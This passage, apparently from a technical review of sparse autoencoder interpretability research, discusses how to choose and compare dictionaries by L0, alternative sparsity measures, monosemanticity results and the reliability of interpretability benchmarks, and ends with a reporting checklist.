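Other recent results are mixed. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design with $k$ at 40, 80, 160 and 320. The highest value did best in every setting on SAE Probes, a probing benchmark, but not always on SAEBench. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how changes in language, script and wording affect which latents fire, and found the same pattern with low-L0 and high-L0 dictionaries. *Less is Enough* (2026) used latents to generate varied training data, and found that changing $k$ had only a mild effect on final performance.

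The last two studies use many latents together, so errors in individual latents may partly cancel. L0 should matter more to someone who relies on a single latent, for example to steer a model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents help explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints, but they did not test this.

### Other measures reward the same mistakes

Replacing L0 with another sparsity measure doesn't solve the problem. The table compares the two dictionaries from the introduction. All decoder directions have length 1, and tokens with no active latents have an effective count of zero.

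| Measure (lower is better) | A: "mammal", "pig" | B: "mammal other than a pig", "pig" | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | B |
| Mean L1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | B |
| Mean effective count, order 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | B |
| Bits to say which latents fired | 1.008 | 0.896 | B |
| Decoder similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$ | 0 | 0.71 | A |
| Polysemanticity, $P$ | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The dictionary with absorption scores better than the correct one on all four sparsity measures, and worse only on the two measures that use the latents' directions. Of these two, $P$ requires knowing the true features. Decoder similarity does not, but in a dictionary with thousands of latents, a few cases of absorption would barely change the average. It could also give a correct dictionary a worse score if the network's own features overlap.

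Changing the training penalty doesn't reliably help either. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that language-model features overlap too much and occur together too often for the usual guarantees of sparse recovery to hold. In their tests, an L1 penalty strong enough to reach an L0 of about 22 shrank values by about 25%. Adding a penalty on squared values made training more stable, but L0 rose above 200 and the latents were still poorly separated.

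### A procedure for choosing L0

No single number is enough to determine the right L0, so the practical approach is to rule out bad values and then choose among the rest based on what the dictionary is for.

1. Fix the model, layer, width and training data first, because the best L0 depends on all of them.
2. Train dictionaries at widely spaced values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with at least two seeds each. Use an architecture that lets the count vary between tokens. If L0 changes during training, start high and lower it.
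3. Compute decoder similarity for each dictionary, leaving out dead latents, whose directions may have stayed close to their random starting points. For comparison, random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.017 for Gemma-2-2b. Discard values of L0 below the point where similarity starts to rise steeply.
4. Compare L0 with the dimension of the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that the Gated SAEs in its benchmark had a median L0 of 127% of that dimension, too high for the code to count as sparse. It calls the 53% it found for JumpReLU borderline.
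5. Test the remaining dictionaries on labelled concepts close to the intended use. Report precision and recall separately, and include a test for absorption, since decoder similarity can miss it.
6. If people will read every active latent, choose the lowest L0 that passes these tests. If the aim is to detect or steer particular concepts, choose the one with the best latents for those concepts, even if its L0 is several times higher.
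7. Repeat the main analysis at the next lower and next higher L0. If a finding appears at only one value, report it as a property of that dictionary rather than of the network.

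## Ranking dictionaries under several measures

The procedure for choosing an L0 works within one series of dictionaries. Comparing dictionaries of different widths or architectures is harder, because the ranking of two that reconstruct equally well can reverse under a different sparsity measure. A fair comparison keeps everything else the same and computes several measures.

### The comparison procedure

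1. Train each kind of dictionary at several levels of sparsity, on the same data in the same order. Pick one from each series so that all of them reconstruct equally well.
2. Encode the same evaluation tokens with every dictionary, using the same context length and numerical precision, and leave out the same special tokens.
3. Rescale all decoder directions to length 1, and compute every measure from the same stored codes.
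4. Plot each measure against reconstruction quality for the whole series, and check whether the curves cross.
5. Repeat with new training seeds, and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

"Equally well" in step 1 could refer to squared error or to the model's prediction loss, and matching dictionaries on L0 instead can change their ranking. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 small with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve what the model computes after the SAE's layer. When the two kinds had a similar L0, their automated interpretability scores were the same. When they raised the prediction loss by a similar amount, the end-to-end SAEs scored higher in layers 2 and 6, presumably because they needed fewer active latents to reach that loss.

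Two series rarely contain dictionaries with exactly the same error, so we usually have to interpolate. For example, Yin and colleagues' TopK dictionaries added 0.353 to the prediction loss at an L0 of 20 and 0.235 at an L0 of 40. The L0 at which they would add 0.30 is 29 if we interpolate on L0 and 27 if we interpolate on its logarithm. That difference of two latents could change the ranking in a close comparison, in which case it's better to train another dictionary near the target error.

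For step 2, Karvonen and colleagues masked start-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, because some public dictionaries were trained without them. They measured sparsity on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens. That is plenty for mean L0 but may not be enough for studying single latents in a wide dictionary. With a million latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on one token in 21,000, or about 195 times in this sample, and rare latents fire far less often.

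Step 4 matters because the rankings that Karvonen and colleagues found depend on the range of L0. Below an L0 of 100, reconstruction quality differed clearly between architectures, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most architectures reconstructed about equally well. Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight evaluations at an L0 of 40 to 200 but often lost that lead above 200. ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all for detecting a concept with a single latent.

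The random seed affects interpretability scores much more than it affects L0. If the number of active latents per token has a standard deviation of 30, its mean over a million independent tokens is accurate to about 0.03. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

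### Three dictionaries and three rankings

Suppose dictionaries P, Q and R reconstruct the same activations equally well. The table uses the simplest description-length formula, in which each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it among the dictionary's $D$ latents.

| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Thresholded L0 | Bits per active latent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
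| P | $2^{14}$ = 16,384 | 60 | 57 | 7 + 14 = 21 | 1,260 |
| Q | $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 | 50 | 48 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 1,350 |
| R | $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | 70 | 45 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 1,610 |

Q is the sparsest by L0, R by thresholded L0, and P by bits.

P and Q swap ranks because Q is 64 times as wide. Naming a latent takes six more bits in Q than in P, which adds 300 bits for 50 active latents, while P's ten extra active latents add 210. The order depends on how precisely we send the values, because a value takes the same number of bits at any width and P has ten more to send. At 16 bits per value, P and Q would need equally long descriptions, and at higher precision Q's would be shorter. The tighter formula based on firing frequencies gives the same order as the table. If all latents within a dictionary fire equally often, it gives 992 bits for P, 1,140 for Q and 1,282 for R.

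R moves from last place to first under thresholded L0 because 25 of its 70 active latents are at or below the cutoff, compared with three of P's and two of Q's. Ordinary L0 counts these weak latents in full, as does the bit formula, where they account for 575 of R's 1,610 bits.

We don't yet know whether R is the best of the three, because we matched the reconstructions with all the latents active, and nobody has measured how well R reconstructs with only the 45 latents above the cutoff. If deleting every value at or below the cutoff left the reconstructions unchanged, R would need 1,035 bits, compared with 1,197 for P and 1,296 for Q, and would rank first by all three measures.

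The loss depends on the directions of the weak latents. If each of the 25 contributes 1% of the activation's length, removing them all takes away 0.25% of its squared length if they are orthogonal and 6.25% if they are parallel. If the original error is 20%, adding 0.25% would leave R nearly matched with P and Q, but adding 6.25% would not.

So after pruning, R needs a new comparison with dictionaries of P's and Q's architectures that match the pruned R's error. If pruning had raised R's error to 23%, and P's architecture could reach 23% with only 44 active latents, R would no longer have an advantage.

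### Changing interpretability at a fixed L0

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini tested whether L0 determines interpretability by holding L0 constant and changing something else. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on image embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, using two image collections, three values of $k$ and three seeds.

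For each setting, they compared an ordinary TopK dictionary with two others, each with a different extra penalty on the activations before selection. The off-support penalty is the L1 norm of the activations that TopK discards. The ratio penalty is the L1 norm of all the activations divided by their L2 norm. This ratio is the square root of the order-2 effective count. Both penalties skip latents that TopK doesn't select anywhere in the batch. Without that exception, the off-support penalty left 2,514 latents dead in one CLIP dictionary, instead of 40.

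Their main measure is the Monosemanticity Score. If $\tilde z_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\tilde z_i\,\tilde z_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}\tilde z_i\,\tilde z_j}$$

Pairs of images that both activate the latent strongly therefore count most. These are the mean scores on ImageNet:

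| Encoder | $k$ | No penalty | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | 64 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| ViT | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT | 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
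| ViT | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

The off-support penalty raised the score in all nine rows and in all nine settings on Open Images, the other image collection. The ratio penalty also raised the score in every setting except SigLIP2 on ImageNet at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, where it fell very slightly. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.003, so those two decreases could be chance, but most of the gains were too large to be. On Open Images at $k = 32$, the off-support penalty raised the score from 0.416 to 0.445 for CLIP, from 0.536 to 0.546 for SigLIP2 and from 0.189 to 0.290 for ViT.

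Neither penalty made reconstruction noticeably worse. The off-support penalty never lowered the explained variance by more than 0.001, and the ratio penalty raised it in every setting.

Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise monosemanticity on validation images, so some improvement in that score is expected. A check using class labels, which they did not use for tuning, supports the result. For each latent, they computed the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among them. At $k = 32$, the off-support penalty raised the average share from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP, from 0.285 to 0.310 for SigLIP2 and from 0.244 to 0.384 for ViT. The only decrease was a tiny one for SigLIP2 at $k = 128$ with the ratio penalty.

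Among dictionaries in the table trained the same way, lower L0 goes with higher monosemanticity. Without a penalty, the difference in monosemanticity between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$ ranges from 0.026 for SigLIP2 to 0.191 for ViT. A change in training can outweigh the effect of L0. In five of the six combinations of encoder and image collection, the dictionary with $k = 64$ and the off-support penalty scored higher than the one with $k = 32$ and no penalty, although it had twice as many active latents.

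The effective count would not have predicted the ranking either. For CLIP at $k = 64$, the ratio penalty lowered the effective count by concentrating the code on its strongest latents. The off-support penalty left the selected values almost unchanged, yet it had the higher monosemanticity score in all 18 settings. It improved which images activate a latent, and no count of active latents per image can measure that.

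When Jacquier and colleagues trained classifiers on only the strongest few latents for each image, the ratio-penalty dictionaries, whose codes were more concentrated, reached high accuracy with fewer latents than the others. A low effective count may therefore be useful to someone who reads only the strongest labels, even if it doesn't make each label more accurate.

All of these results are for image models, and the off-support penalty might work less well for language. The Monosemanticity Score measures image similarity with the same encoder that the dictionary decomposes.

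### L0 and interpretability ratings

For language models, most evidence comes from automated interpretability scores. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a judge reads a generated description of a latent and predicts which of 14 new sequences activate it. Ten of the sequences are random, so a judge that always answers "no" scores 71% if none of those ten activates the latent.

Lower L0 often raised this score. Several of their other evaluations favoured a higher L0:

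- Absorption became less common as L0 rose.
- RAVEL scores rose with L0. This test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) also favoured a high L0. It removes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

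Dictionaries with a moderate L0 sometimes scored best on sparse probing and on Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). SCR tests whether removing latents for an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, corrects a biased classifier.

Other studies also found that automated scores tend to fall as L0 rises, but they found ways to avoid this drop. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries tended to be less interpretable at $k = 128$ than at $k = 32$. A single dictionary trained to reconstruct at every $k$ up to 128 scored almost the same at both values.

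*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs into one larger dictionary, which raises the total L0. The larger dictionary's automated scores were similar to or better than those of the original SAEs. This makes sense because the score is an average over latents and doesn't depend on how many fire together. However, someone reading the label of every active latent would have several times as many to read than with a single SAE.

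Wider dictionaries have longer descriptions, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they generally had higher automated scores, including in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents. Absorption got worse with width for almost every architecture. In the invented example, Q is much wider than P and has a lower L0, so both trends suggest that Q would have the better automated score and P would have less absorption. The ranking by description length would then agree with the ranking by absorption, and the ranking by L0 would agree with the ranking by automated score.

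Human ratings provide much less evidence. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected human ratings for dictionaries near three values of L0, but they did not test whether another sparsity measure would have predicted the ratings better. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. They also cite a study in which automated judgements correlated with human ones.

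### How far to trust the ratings

A small difference in an interpretability score may be noise. To measure the noise, Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores differ reliably at the 95% level only if the gap between them is larger than

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

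| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest difference in TPP that can be reliably detected is almost as large as the TPP score itself. Both TPP and SCR have more serious problems. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on. On synthetic data with known features, TPP with 10 latents removed did not correlate with how well a dictionary's directions matched the features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends using neither metric, so higher TPP scores at high L0 are weak evidence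 for raising L0.

Sparse probing performed better. But on the same synthetic data, the best L0 depends on the measure, even with perfect knowledge of the features. Decoder directions still matched the true features well at a high L0, but in most architectures latents fired less accurately past a certain L0. A researcher who wants directions for steering could therefore prefer a higher L0 than one who wants to know when a feature is present.

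Chanin could not test automated interpretability in this way, because synthetic features have no text to describe. As a control, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on the same network with its initial random weights. The dictionaries for the trained network had only slightly higher automated interpretability scores. A high score therefore means that a description predicts when a latent fires, but it is only weak evidence that the latent represents something the network learned.

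In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello propose a test for polysemanticity metrics. According to their theorem, requiring a lower L0 or a lower error never lowers the minimum achievable polysemanticity. They reason that a valid metric should therefore rate a dictionary as more polysemantic than another if it has both a lower L0 and a lower error.

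They applied this to nine SAEBench scores for TopK and ReLU dictionaries on Gemma. For every pair in which one dictionary was at least as good on both L0 and error and better on one of them, they checked whether the metric rated that dictionary as less polysemantic, which counts as a violation. A perfect metric would have a violation rate of 0%, and a random one 50%. They also calculated a rank correlation over all the dictionaries, where +1 is ideal. These are seven of the nine metrics:

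| Metric | Violations, TopK | Violations, ReLU | Correlation, TopK | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| SCR | 61% | 86% | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| TPP | 53% | 86% | +0.13 | −0.49 |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% | +0.18 | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% | +0.19 | −0.30 |

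No metric clearly passed. Sparse probing, feature splitting and absorption were on the right side of chance for TopK dictionaries, but only weakly, and every correlation was negative for ReLU dictionaries. (The introduction also announces results for GPT-2, but the paper gives them only for Gemma.)

The test is less decisive than it appears from these numbers, because the theorem covers only the best possible dictionaries. A well-trained dictionary can beat a badly trained one on L0, error and monosemanticity at once, and even a perfect metric would then produce a violation.

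Width probably also affects the result. Within one architecture at one width, lower L0 normally comes with higher error, so a dictionary with both lower L0 and lower error is likely to be wider. Wider dictionaries also have higher automated interpretability scores, and that alone would make automated interpretability fail the test. Mencattini and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

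Although automated interpretability failed, its scores mostly agree with the usual sparsity–fidelity ranking. In 89% of the TopK pairs and 99% of the ReLU pairs, the dictionary with the better L0 and error also had the better automated score. If the theory applies to these dictionaries, both the scores and the ranking could be wrong about which latents are monosemantic.

A good interpretability score also doesn't guarantee that latents are useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of L0. They compared automated interpretability with steering, which they tested by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations and having a judge rate the resulting text. Kendall's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 if they order every pair oppositely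 to 1 if they order every pair the same way.

Over all 90 SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. The agreement depended strongly on L0:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's coefficient | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from chance. Each column includes SAEs for all three language models, so part of the agreement may come from differences between the models. When Wang and colleagues kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved greatly but the agreement disappeared. Automated interpretability rankings are therefore a poor way to choose a dictionary for steering, especially at a high L0.

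### The comparison that is missing

No study cited here computes L0, thresholded L0, an effective count and description length for the same trained dictionaries and then checks which ranking best agrees with interpretability ratings. Karvonen and colleagues explored an evaluation based on description length but give no results for it. Mencattini and colleagues measure sparsity only by mean L0. Jacquier and colleagues come closest, because they vary how concentrated the code is while keeping $k$ fixed, but they don't compute description lengths. None of these comparisons includes human ratings.

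SAEBench already includes more than 200 dictionaries and their scores, so a researcher could encode one set of tokens with all of them and compute the other measures. Dictionaries with similar errors but very different widths would be the most informative, because their rankings by L0 and description length are most likely to differ. Since automated scores rise with width, the study would also need a measure of absorption and, ideally, human raters who don't know which dictionary a latent comes from.

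### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares dictionaries should report:

- the model, layer, architecture, width, number of training tokens and number of training seeds
- the evaluation text, number of tokens, context length, excluded tokens and numerical precision
- squared error and the increase in prediction loss for each dictionary
- mean L0 with the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, measured with the test-time threshold
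- thresholded L0 at three or more cutoffs, given as fractions of the activation's length, and the reconstruction error after removing the values below each cutoff
- the part of L0 that comes from latents firing on more than 10% of tokens, and the number of dead latents
- the order and weighting of any effective count
- bits per token, with the precision of the values and a note on whether the total includes the residual and the decoder
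- interpretability scores with their spread over seeds, and how the latents were sampled
- the range of reconstruction quality over which the ranking holds, and where the curves cross
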